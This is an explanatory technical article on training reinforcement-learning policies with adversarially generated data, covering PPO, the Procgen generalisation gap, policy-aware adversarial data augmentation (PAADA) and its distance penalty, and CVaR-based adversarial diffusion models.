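# Training reinforcement-learning policies on adversarially generated trajectories

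## The generalisation gap and the idea of training on worst-case data

In reinforcement learning, a program, today usually a neural network, learns to act by trial and error, guided by rewards. Such networks have beaten professional players at Go and StarCraft, but a network that scores well in the situations it trained on often scores badly in slightly different ones. One remedy, called adversarial data augmentation, is to generate extra data on which the network currently does badly and train on them together with the ordinary data. This can help only if the generated data are hard in a way the network can learn from, and such data are difficult to produce.

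### Learning from reward

Maze is a small video game in which a mouse has to find the one piece of cheese in a maze. At every step the program that plays it receives the current picture, the state, and picks an action: up, down, left or right. The cheese brings 10 points and nothing else brings any. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, here a neural network with the picture as its input. One run of the policy yields a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ applied once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, cheese on the third move is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 points, and cheese on the tenth move only 3.9. (Experiments on games like this one often set γ at 0.999, so that distant cheese keeps nearly all its worth.)

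A value function, often a second output of the same network, estimates the return the policy will collect from a given state onwards. The algorithm learns which moves were good by comparing the return that followed each one with this estimate. Suppose the estimate at a fork is 6. The mouse turns right and the return from there is 8.1, so the advantage of that move, the return minus the estimate, is 2.1. A left turn into a dead end, where time runs out, has a return of 0 and an advantage of −6.

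Policy-gradient methods turn these numbers into changes of the network's weights θ. They adjust the weights so as to increase

$$L^{PG}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

where π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the action a_t in the state s_t, Â_t is the estimated advantage of that action, and Ê_t is the average over all recorded steps. An increase in this quantity makes "right" more probable at the fork and "left" less so.

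The formula assumes that the present policy produced the data. After one change of the weights the recorded trajectories already come from a slightly older policy, and repeated changes on the same recordings often push the policy much too far, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed. Their algorithm, PPO, removes the incentive for large changes. It works with the ratio ρ_t between the new and the old probability of the recorded action, and clips it:

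$$L^{CLIP}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If ε = 0.2 and the old probability of turning right is 0.5, the objective rewards increasing that probability up to 0.6 and is flat beyond that. The minimum keeps the unclipped term wherever a change has made things worse, so the objective still rewards undoing that change. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. PPO has since spread well beyond games and robots. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from the same clipped objective.

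### Procgen and the generalisation gap

A policy that finds the cheese in 500 training mazes may have learned to search mazes or may have memorised 500 routes, and its return in those mazes is the same either way. The generalisation gap distinguishes the two cases. It is the policy's return in its training environments minus its return in new environments of the same kind. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats performance in unseen situations as a field of its own. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no further training in those situations.

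Measuring the gap requires a large supply of new environments, which the Atari games long used as the standard test do not offer. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates every level. In Maze, the program varies the layout and the size, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25. In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the far right, it varies the platforms, crates and obstacles. They recommend training a policy on 500 levels of a game (200 in the easy mode) and then testing it on the full range of levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the easy version, training on the first 200 levels and testing on the levels after them.

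With PPO, Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. When they trained policies on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game, the policies became competent on the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. More surprisingly, in many games a larger training set also raised the return on the training levels. Variety apparently made the games easier to learn, which is part of the appeal of augmentation when only 200 levels are available instead of 10,000.

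A small generalisation gap does not show that a policy is good. Cobbe and colleagues point out that in some games the gap is small because the return is poor on both training and new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compares both returns with that of a policy that picks its actions at random on the same levels. In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem, PPO policies trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels earned 2.88 on new levels. Random play earned 3.15, a difference within the noise. Training for 25 million steps raised the return on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. The return on new levels did not change, so all the additional learning was specific to the training levels.

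A reported generalisation gap is also hard to interpret unless we know how the tester picked actions. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari's policies scored 5.93 on new levels when the program sampled each action from the policy's probabilities. The same networks scored 0.60 when the program always took the most probable action, which is lower than the 1.17 scored by random play.

### From attack to augmentation

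Neural networks give wrong outputs for some inputs that are almost identical to ordinary ones. An adversarial example is such an input made on purpose. To make one from an image x for a network f, researchers search for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated the effect for image classifiers in 2014, and within a few years others had applied adversarial examples to reinforcement learning.

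A single wrong action may not lower a game-playing policy's score, so attacking a policy is a different problem from attacking a classifier. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, illustrate this with Pong. Altering the image has no effect on the score while the ball is far from the paddle, but when the ball is about to arrive, an alteration too small to notice switches the action from up to down, and the paddle misses. They therefore attacked only at steps where the policy gave its most probable action a much higher probability than its least probable one. On five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the steps reduced reward on average as much as attacking every step, the tactic Huang and colleagues had proposed at about the same time.

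An attack ends there, with the reward lost and the policy unchanged. Augmentation starts from the same kind of search and then trains the policy on what the search found. If R(θ, δ) is the expected return of a policy with weights θ on data altered by δ, the aim is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_\delta\ R(\theta,\delta)$$

with some limit on δ. The attacker solves the inner problem for one fixed θ. Augmentation has to solve it again as θ changes, because data that defeated last week's policy may be easy for this week's. The measure of success differs too. An attacker counts the reward that the policy lost, while augmentation has worked only if the policy afterwards earns more in environments that the search never touched. Any δ that lowers the return will serve an attacker. For training, the altered data must also contain a correct lesson.

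Morimoto and Doya framed robust reinforcement learning as a contest with a disturber in 2005, and Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) brought deep networks to the idea in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated robot to walk or run while a second network pushed at its feet or torso. The second network received the negative of the robot's reward, and each network learned in turn while the other stayed fixed. Robots trained this way coped better with body masses and friction values that they had not met in training. The training mostly did not reduce performance in undisturbed conditions, which is the usual worry with this approach. The best adversarially trained policies scored higher than the best ordinary ones on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), tied on a third task, and scored about one per cent lower on Hopper and Swimmer.

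Zhang and Guo (2021), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation*, brought the idea to Procgen. Their method alters the states that the policy has visited, so that the policy's objective falls, and trains on a blend of altered and original data. They present it as the first use of adversarial data augmentation to improve generalisation in reinforcement learning. That claim needs a narrow reading, since Pinto and colleagues had also trained on deliberately hard trajectories and had also wanted policies that carry over to new conditions. What Zhang and Guo added was the alteration of recorded data, and the test on unseen game levels. (They write that a Procgen game can generate at most 500 levels. In Cobbe and colleagues' account the supply is practically endless, and 500 is the recommended size of the training set.)

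### Robust to what

These experiments test different kinds of robustness, and a policy that has one kind may not have the others. Lin and colleagues used knowledge of the policy to choose how to alter its input. Pinto and colleagues changed the physics. Procgen changes only the level.

The evidence is against the idea that training on worst-case data helps policies generalise. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari policies trained against worst-case changes to the picture on plainer changes that were not fitted to the policy, such as different brightness, a slight rotation or a shift by a pixel or two. The adversarially trained policies were more vulnerable to several of these changes than policies with ordinary training. In the game BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees brought the score down to 2, while an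 attack computed against the policy itself left it at 15. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that certified adversarial training, which is designed to guarantee resistance to small alterations, limits how well policies generalise.

A policy can resist one kind of disturbance better than another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tested finished policies with random noise added to their actions, and also against an opponent trained from scratch against each policy. Policies from Pinto and colleagues' method, which uses a single opponent, held up fairly well under the noise. Policies from the newer method, which uses a group of opponents, performed strongly against the trained opponent.

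Pinto and colleagues argue that resistance to pushes should carry over to changed physics. Higher friction acts on a robot like an additional force at the points of contact, so a policy that has learned to withstand many forces has in effect experienced many levels of friction. No similar argument links resistance to pushes or altered pixels with performance in a new maze. Only a test on new levels can show whether training on hard data improves play on them.

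### Why the lowest return is the wrong target

Suppose a generator can redraw the maze to minimise the policy's return. It can do this by walling in the cheese, so that every policy earns the minimum return of 0. The policy learns nothing from this maze because all actions lead to the same return, so none has an advantage over another and the policy gradient is zero on average, with some noise. A maze that the policy fails but could have solved is worth training on, but it also gives a return of 0, so the return alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

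Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 per cent of the levels in each Procgen game can be solved, so training on randomly drawn levels rarely includes an impossible one. A search for the levels with the lowest return, however, favours the impossible ones.

Pinto and colleagues describe their method as a stand-in for training on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the mean return over the worst share α of trajectories. Giving the opponent more force corresponds to a smaller α. However, very large forces made learning unstable, and in the extreme case an opponent "can always prevent the protagonist from achieving the task". A fixed limit on the force may not be enough to prevent this. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that, in the same method, the opponent can learn faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

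Altered recordings can be misleading even when they show a possible situation. Zhang and Guo's generator changes the image but keeps the recorded action and reward. If it changes a maze image so much that the mouse appears to be at a different fork, where the cheese is to the left, the recorded reward is still for turning right. Training on that recording teaches the policy to turn the wrong way. Zhang and Guo call this kind of change over-deviation.

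## Generate harder versions of the states the policy has visited

The simplest kind of adversarial generator needs neither a model of the game nor a second agent. One example is policy-aware adversarial data augmentation (PAADA), which alters states the policy has already visited. Zhang and Guo tested it on Procgen and presented it at a 2022 ICML workshop. The method is called "policy-aware" because its changes follow the gradient of the policy's training objective. Ordinary augmentation crops, rotates or recolours images without regard to what the policy has learned.

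### One epoch of PAADA

An epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the networks. For the first 50 epochs PAADA is plain PPO, presumably because the gradients of an untrained policy would give a search nothing useful to follow. Every later epoch runs like this:

1. The current policy plays the training levels and records trajectories.
2. For each recorded step, with state s_t, action a_t and reward r_t, a search starts at s = s_t and looks for the state that minimises

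$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s)\,\bigl(r_t-V(s)\bigr)+w\,\lVert s-s_t\rVert^2$$

3. The search is gradient descent on the picture. With step size η, it repeats

$$s\leftarrow s-\eta\,\nabla_s\Bigl[\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s)\,\bigl(r_t-V(s)\bigr)+w\,\lVert s-s_t\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

   until the gradient is nearly zero or the steps run out. The result is the altered state ŝ_t.

4. The altered step keeps the recorded action and reward. Its advantage is new, r_t − V(ŝ_t), because the value function gives a different estimate for the altered picture.
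5. PAADA blends altered and original steps into one trajectory (the augmentation degree ν sets the proportion) and updates the policy and the value function on the blend with PPO.

Steps 2 and 3 keep the weights fixed and change the picture, the reverse of ordinary training. The first term of the objective is the recorded step's contribution to the policy-gradient objective, which training is meant to increase and the search is meant to decrease. The second is the distance penalty, multiplied by w. Zhang and Guo use the plain policy-gradient objective for the search and PPO's clipped objective for the update. Clipping would have no purpose in the search because the policy does not change during it.

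### Good moves and bad moves

Suppose for now that the advantage stays fixed during the search. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the policy is certain of the action, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. If the recorded move was good, with a positive advantage, the first term is lowest where the policy would hardly ever make that move. The search therefore changes the picture of the fork, where the mouse correctly went right, into one where the policy no longer tends to go right. If the move was bad, the first term is positive and shrinks to 0 as the policy becomes certain of repeating it. The search then changes the picture of the dead end into one where the policy is even more likely to enter it. Training on the altered steps has the opposite effect in both cases, making the good move more likely and the bad one less likely.

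For a bad move, the first term cannot go below 0, so the search soon cannot lower it any further. The term has no lower bound for a good move, and only the penalty stops the picture from drifting away indefinitely.

In PAADA the advantage does not in fact stay fixed, since V(s) changes along with the picture. The gradient of the first term has two parts:

$$\bigl(r_t-V(s)\bigr)\,\nabla_s\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s)\,\nabla_s V(s)$$

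Since −log π is never negative, descent along the second part lowers V(s), so the search is biased toward pictures with a low estimated return, whatever the move was. The fork in the Maze example had a return of 8.1, an estimate of 6 and an advantage of 2.1. If the altered picture has an estimate of 4, the recomputed advantage is 4.1, and the altered step counts about twice as much in the update. The extra weight is useful if the picture still shows the same fork and the estimate of 4 is an error. But if the picture now shows a worse place, a return of 8.1 is not available from there, and the update strongly reinforces the move on false evidence.

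The advantage can also change sign. A poor move with a return of 2 and an estimate of 6 has an advantage of −4. If altering the picture lowers the estimate to 1, the advantage becomes +1. Training on the altered step then makes the move more probable, even though it was a mistake in the game.

(These numbers treat r_t as the return from step t onwards. Zhang and Guo write r_t for the reward of a single step, and in Maze that reading would ruin the method. Every move before the cheese has a reward of 0, so every such move with a positive estimate would have a negative advantage, correct turns included. Anyone who reimplements PAADA for a game with rare rewards should use the return.)

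The search also doesn't quite minimise the policy's return, although Zhang and Guo describe it as minimising the expected reward. It minimises the policy-gradient objective, which is useful in training because its gradient with respect to the weights matches that of the return. The objective's value for a single picture doesn't measure the return. Suppose that left and right both lead to the cheese in the same number of moves. The search can then cut the probability of "right" from 0.73 to 0.02, which greatly lowers the objective but doesn't reduce the return. A more accurate description of the results is states where the policy departs from its recorded actions, which will often be states where it plays badly.

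### Where the penalty comes from

The distance penalty comes from work on classifiers. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, wanted a network whose loss ℓ stays low on the worst data distribution P within some distance B of the original distribution P₀:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le B}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(\theta;Z)\right]$$

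Here W is a transport (Wasserstein) distance. Moving one unit of probability mass from z₀ to z takes c(z, z₀) units of work, and W is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other.

For a deep network nobody can search through all distributions within that limit. Sinha and colleagues therefore gave up the limit B and charged a price w for each unit of transport. For a continuous loss and cost, the two sides of the following equation are equal:

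$$\sup_P\left\{\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta;Z)]-w\,W(P,P_0)\right\}=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\sup_z\left\{\ell(\theta;z)-w\,c(z,Z)\right\}\right]$$

A computer can approximate the right-hand side because the search over distributions has split into a separate search for each data point. Under a shared limit, moving one point a long way leaves less distance for the others. Penalizing movement at a fixed rate removes that shared limit, so each point can move as far as the increase in loss justifies.

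Classification data come as pairs of an image x and a label y, and the network should cope with changed images, not with wrong labels. Sinha and colleagues handle this through the cost:

$$c\bigl((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\bigr)=\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y_0\}$$

The distance between examples with different labels is infinite, so the search never changes a label. PAADA's objective follows from replacing the image with the state s and the label with the pair (a_t, r_t). The maximisation also becomes a minimisation, because training increases the policy-gradient objective but would decrease a loss. When the search holds the action and reward fixed, the infinite term disappears and the distance term reduces to w‖s − s_t‖². Keeping the recorded action and reward is thus part of PAADA's distance measure.

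Zhang and Guo start from a slightly different constraint, a distance limit for each individual state, and treat the penalised problem as equivalent "with a proper Lagrangian parameter". That is a fair heuristic for a single state, but PAADA uses one w for all states, which does not impose the same distance limit on each. States move much further where the objective is steep than where it is flat. In the version by Sinha and colleagues, the limit applies to the average distance over the data set, which they compute after the search.

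Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, adopted the penalty for a purpose much closer to PAADA's. They wanted a classifier trained on one kind of image to work on unseen kinds, so they added the altered images to the training set. They also measured distance by activations in the network's last hidden layer, so two images can count as close even if their pixels differ a great deal. After training on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, networks that used this distance did better on unseen kinds of digits, such as photographed house numbers, than networks that used pixel distance. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy on three of four unseen collections for every value of the penalty they tried. Accuracy dropped on the fourth, USPS, which closely resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues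 think this happened because a search for worst cases doesn't produce images so similar to the originals.

PAADA has the same aim as the 2018 method but measures distance on the state itself, which in Procgen means pixels. A Procgen picture has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. If the values range from 0 to 1, darkening the entire picture by lowering every value by 0.1 gives a squared distance of about 123, while repainting a patch of 4 × 4 pixels from black to white gives 48. In a large maze that patch is enough to remove a piece of wall, so the change that can make a different move correct has the smaller distance. It is unknown whether a distance between activations would work better for PAADA, but the evidence from digits makes it worth trying.

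### How far a state moves

A policy with a one-number state is enough to see the penalty at work. Let the probability of the recorded action be π(a|s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), let the recorded state be s_t = 1, and fix the advantage at 0.5. At the start the policy takes the action with probability 0.73. The slope of log π is 1 − π, so the search comes to rest where

$$0.5\,\bigl(1-\pi(a\mid s)\bigr)=2w\,(1-s)$$

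With w = 0.5, this happens at s ≈ 0.85, where the probability is 0.70. The altered state is slightly harder than the original and still resembles it. Reducing w tenfold, to 0.05, moves the state more than thirty times as far, to s ≈ −3.9, where the probability is 0.02.

| Penalty w | Altered state, advantage 0.5 | Probability there | Altered state, advantage −0.5 | Probability there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
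| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | −3.9 | 0.02 | 1.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | −24 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.65 | 0.93 |

The right half of the table repeats the calculation for a bad move. Even at w = 0.01, the state shifts by only 1.65, compared with 25 for the good move. A weak penalty therefore distorts the pictures paired with good moves far more than those paired with bad ones.

The same reasoning works for states of any size. Wherever the search comes to rest, the gradient of the whole objective is zero, so the slope of the first term and the slope of the penalty cancel:

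$$\nabla_s\Bigl[\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s)\,\bigl(r_t-V(s)\bigr)\Bigr]_{s=\hat s_t}=-2w\,(\hat s_t-s_t)$$

$$\lVert\hat s_t-s_t\rVert=\frac{1}{2w}\,\Bigl\lVert\nabla_s\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s)\,(r_t-V(s))\bigr]_{s=\hat s_t}\Bigr\rVert$$

Zhang and Guo set w to 0.01, so a state that comes to rest has moved by 50 times the norm of this gradient.

The formula uses the gradient at the end of the search, which is unknown beforehand. An approximation by Volpi and colleagues implies that the gradient at the start is a good substitute if the penalty is strong enough. In the example, the starting gradient is 0.134. For w = 0.5, it gives a displacement of 0.13, close to the true 0.15. For w = 0.05, it gives 1.3, far below the true 4.9, because log π becomes steeper as the state moves away.

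Sinha and colleagues show that the penalty is strong enough when it outweighs the curvature of the loss. The search then has a single optimum, and gradient steps approach it quickly. In the example this requires w to exceed 0.0625, so only the first row of the table qualifies. Below this threshold, the altered state can change abruptly with w. Suppose the search starts at s_t = 3 with an advantage of 0.5 and runs to its end in small steps. With w = 0.030 it stops at 2.05, where the probability of the action is still 0.89. With w = 0.029 it stops at −5.6, where the probability is 0.004. A penalty that has worked so far may be very close to a value where the altered state changes this abruptly.

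Sinha and colleagues checked the condition on MNIST digits. It held for 98 per cent of the images with the penalty they used for training, but failed for more than 10 per cent with half that penalty. The check is meaningful only for networks with smooth activation functions. For ReLU networks, whose activation function has a kink at zero, finding the worst alteration is NP-hard, and gradient steps are not guaranteed to find it. PAADA's experiments used the IMPALA architecture, which contains ReLUs, so the penalty is a heuristic in those experiments, however strong it is.

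Zhang and Guo also do not give the scale of the pixels, so readers cannot judge whether 0.01 is a strong or a weak penalty. If the values run from 0 to 255, every squared distance is about 65,000 times what it would be on a scale from 0 to 1, and a w of 0.01 is equivalent to a w of about 650 on the smaller scale. They describe no step that returns altered values to the valid range, so an altered picture could contain colours that no screen can display. Anyone who reuses the setting should first measure how far the states move.

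### Settings and cost

Zhang and Guo used a step size η of 10, at most 50 search steps per state and 256 transitions per trajectory. The search stopped early if the squared norm of the gradient fell below 5 × 10⁻⁶. Training ran for 3,054 epochs, including the 50 of plain PPO.

Under these settings, with the one-number policy, w = 0.01 and an advantage of 0.5, the search moves the state from 1 to −0.3, then to −3.0 and then to −7.0. After these three steps the action's probability is below 0.001. The search stops near −24 after about 26 steps.

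The right step size η depends on the penalty weight w. In each step, the penalty alone multiplies the state's distance from the original by 1 − 2ηw. With η = 10 and w = 0.01, that factor is 0.8, and the state settles. With w = 0.5, it is −9, and the state jumps back and forth across the original, landing farther away each time. Raising w above 0.1 to keep the states closer, while leaving the step size at 10, will therefore drive them farther away.

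The early stop can leave some states unchanged. The search begins at the original state, where the slope of the penalty is zero. If the policy is almost certain of the recorded action, log π and its slope are usually close to zero too, so the search ends before its first step and the original state enters the "adversarial" trajectory. This is reasonable, but it means that PAADA can alter a smaller share of steps than the augmentation degree suggests.

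Each search step needs a forward and a backward pass through the networks. With up to 50 steps per state, a trajectory of 256 transitions takes up to 12,800 gradient computations, and an epoch with one trajectory from each of 500 training levels takes up to 6.4 million. PPO itself goes over each transition only a few times. A GPU can search from many states at once because the searches are independent, but the steps for each state must run one after another. Sinha and colleagues used 15 search steps per image, and their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The ratio may differ in reinforcement learning, where part of the time goes into running the game.

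Zhang and Guo's algorithm alters every state in a trajectory, then picks at random which altered steps to use. At the setting they tested, ν = 0.5, it uses half of them. Picking the steps first and altering only those would give the same kind of training data with half the searches.

Volpi and colleagues also took many search steps per image, 15 for digits and 50 for street scenes. But they alternated a few rounds of searching with 100 or 500 training updates, and kept the altered images in the training set. PAADA starts from newly recorded states in every epoch. This takes more computation, but the altered states fit the current policy, and the penalty keeps each one close to a state that really occurred. In the 2018 method, a later round can start from images that an earlier round altered, so the images can move further from the real data.

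### Old labels on new pictures

Over-deviation begins when the recorded action and its return no longer fit the altered image. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a harmless change as one that preserves the value of the state, the value of each action and the policy, a condition it calls optimality invariance. Cropping usually meets this condition in robot tasks where the robot is in the middle of the image. Flipping meets it only if left and right are also swapped in the recorded action.

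PAADA is in tension with this condition because it searches for pictures where the policy's probabilities and the value estimate differ from those for the original. It assumes that these differences are network errors and that the truth about the state has not changed. This is plausible for small pixel changes, which rarely move a wall, but less certain for larger ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that a picture with an unchanged action and reward is valid only near the original, and that this inherently limits how much variety such methods can add. A large w keeps the labels correct but yields pictures similar to those the policy has already seen.

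An observation by Sinha and colleagues suggests that the gamble is worse for a policy that has already become robust. They altered a handwritten 8 until various networks misclassified it. The mistakes of the network trained with their own method looked reasonable to a human, and a picture that it classified as a 3 had begun to resemble a 3. The label "8" is then wrong, or at least doubtful. If policies behave similarly, the alterations would increasingly change what the pictures show as training succeeds, and a w that was safe in the early epochs might later produce mislabelled data. Nobody seems to have checked this for PAADA, though it would be easy to compare altered pictures from different epochs.

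There is some theory on the effect of distance. Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, study policies that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. Their generator has no adversary. It makes new transitions by interpolating between two recorded ones, including the action and the reward. They compare the environment's transition function P, which gives the next state and reward, with the function P* that the synthetic data imply:

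$$\lVert P-P^*\rVert\le\lVert(s_{t+1},r_t)-(s^*_{t+1},r^*_t)\rVert+C\,(\delta_s+\delta_a)$$

Stars mark synthetic data, δ_s and δ_a are the distances of the synthetic state and action from the recorded ones, and C measures how sharply the synthetic transitions vary. Keeping the recorded action makes δ_a zero, but the distances between states remain. This is only an upper bound, which they describe as coarse, so a distant state may still be harmless. To limit these distances, they interpolate each state only with a neighbour, either the preceding or following state in the same trajectory or the nearest state anywhere in the data. They consider physical measurements, such as those of a simulated walking robot, more sensitive to careless mixing than images, which contain much redundant information. PAADA's tests used only images, so its penalty may need much more care on a robot's joint angles.

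Even when the recorded action is right, it causes another problem because the current policy no longer typically chooses it. In the one-number example, the policy would choose the recorded action about 2% of the time at the altered state −3.9, but the data contain it every time. PPO's clipping reduces the effect. With ε = 0.2, the objective rewards raising the action's probability only from 0.02 to 0.024, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 at the mildly altered state. One epoch of training on a drastically altered good move therefore changes the move's probability there only slightly, which limits both the benefit and the damage.

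### States without consequences

Zhang and Guo call the altered steps an adversarial trajectory, but the steps need not come from any run of the game, because each search uses only its own state. The mouse may stand at a fork in one altered picture and behind a wall it could not have crossed in the next. Ma and colleagues accordingly list PAADA under observation augmentation, separate from methods that generate trajectories.

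PAADA can tolerate this because its advantage, r_t − V(ŝ_t), doesn't use the next altered state. An algorithm that learns from pairs of successive states, such as Q-learning, would learn from the same data that the mouse can walk through walls. The restriction also limits what the policy can learn from PAADA. If the altered picture leads the policy to turn left where it used to turn right, the recorded data doesn't include what happens in the left-hand corridor. The policy can therefore practise the decision, but not handling its consequences or recovering from a mistake.

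Sinha and colleagues had already tried a version with consequences, in a small reinforcement-learning experiment that predates PAADA by four years. (It is one more reason to read PAADA's claim to be the first of its kind narrowly.) The task was to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps. At each step the simulator produced a next state ŝ, and in the general form of the method an adversary replaces it by

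$$\arg\min_s\left\{r(s)+\gamma\max_a Q(s,a)+w\,c(s,\hat s)\right\}$$

where Q(s, a) is the learned estimate of the return after action a in state s. In the experiment they left out the Q term, so the adversary looked only at the immediate reward, which is highest when the pole is upright. The adversary was therefore not policy-aware. But the reward was a known function of the state, so no outdated label could arise, and the altered state took the place of the next state in the learning update.

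Both agents were then tested under changed physics. When the pole's mass was doubled, the ordinary agent kept it up for 150 steps on average and the adversarially trained agent for 334. With a pole of half the length, the averages were 245 and 400, and with five times the gravity, they were 190 and 399. Both agents reached nearly the full 400 steps in the original task and easier versions of it. The experiment was very small, with a state of two numbers and a table instead of a network, and it tested changed physics rather than new levels. It also required a formula for the reward at any altered state, which recorded video game frames do not provide.

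## Generate whole low-return trajectories with a learned model

PAADA alters states separately and doesn't generate what would follow from them. A learned model of the environment can do this by predicting the reward and next state from a state and an action. If the policy then acts in each predicted state, the result is a trajectory whose steps follow from one another. The model also predicts new rewards, so old rewards don't have to fit altered states, but the new rewards are only as reliable as the model.

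A learned model normally produces good and bad outcomes in about the same proportions as the environment. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) presents AD-RRL, a method that steers the model toward bad outcomes. It generates short trajectories on which the current policy earns little, and trains the policy on them. Two other methods, RAMBO and MORAL, use pessimistic models to train policies from only a fixed set of recordings.

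### From noise to a trajectory

Most environment models predict one time step at a time and use each prediction as the input for the next, so errors accumulate. If the first predicted state has a robot's foot slightly too low, the second prediction starts from a position the robot was never in. A few steps later, the predicted robot may be falling for no physical reason. *World Models via Policy-Guided Trajectory Diffusion* (Rigter, Yamada and Posner, 2023) introduces PolyGRAD, a model that instead generates all the time steps together. AD-RRL extends PolyGRAD.

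PolyGRAD is a diffusion model. In training, it adds random noise to recorded trajectories, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that hardly anything else remains, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate a trajectory, it starts from pure noise τ_N and removes the noise in N small steps. Each denoising step draws a slightly cleaner trajectory from a normal distribution:

$$\tau_{i-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu_\phi(\tau_i,i),\ \Sigma_i\bigr)$$

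The mean comes from the network, whose weights are φ, and the covariance Σ_i follows a fixed schedule.

Actions are harder to generate, because the policy cannot choose an action in a state that has not been generated yet. PolyGRAD also starts with random actions. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished states and shifts the actions toward those the current policy would probably take in them. It then denoises the states and rewards to fit the actions. It also replaces the first state with one from the recordings, so every generated trajectory starts in a state the robot has actually been in.

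The evidence that this solves the problem of accumulating errors is mixed. In tests on simulated robots, PolyGRAD trained on ten-step trajectories had the lowest errors of all the models on Walker2d. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, a diffusion model that predicted one step at a time was more accurate, though it was also the slowest model tested. PolyGRAD's errors were larger when Rigter and colleagues trained it on trajectories of 50 or 200 steps. They used ten steps for training policies, and AD-RRL does the same. An episode in Hopper can last 1,000 steps, so a "whole" trajectory here is a short excerpt that would not include a fall 15 steps after it starts.

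### Conditional value at risk and its cap

AD-RRL aims for a policy with a high CVaR, the mean return over the worst share α of trajectories. If Z(τ) is the return of a trajectory τ, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Z\mid Z\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\bigr]$$

where VaR_α(Z), the value at risk, is the return that marks off the worst share α. Suppose a policy has ten equally likely trajectories with returns of 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 and 11. The mean is 7. With α = 0.2 only the worst two count, and the CVaR is 3.

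The same number has a second definition, called the dual form, in which an adversary reweights the trajectories:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\xi(\tau)\,Z(\tau)\bigr]\qquad\text{with}\quad 0\le\xi(\tau)\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi(\tau)]=1$$

A weight ξ of 2 makes a trajectory count as if it were twice as likely. With α = 0.2, no weight may exceed 5. The adversary lowers the mean return most by giving a weight of 5 to each of the two trajectories with the lowest returns, 2 and 4, and 0 to the rest. The mean is then (5 × 2 + 5 × 4)/10 = 3. Without the cap, it would put a weight of 10 on the worst trajectory, and the mean would drop to 2.

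The dual form links CVaR to changed physics, because making some trajectories more likely has the same effect as changing the probabilities of the events in them. If a robot slips in 4 per cent of its runs, an adversary with a cap of 5 can raise that to 20 per cent, so a policy with a high CVaR is prepared for a floor where slips are five times as common. The cap applies to the whole trajectory, so the adversary can use it on one very unlikely slip or spread it over many small disturbances.

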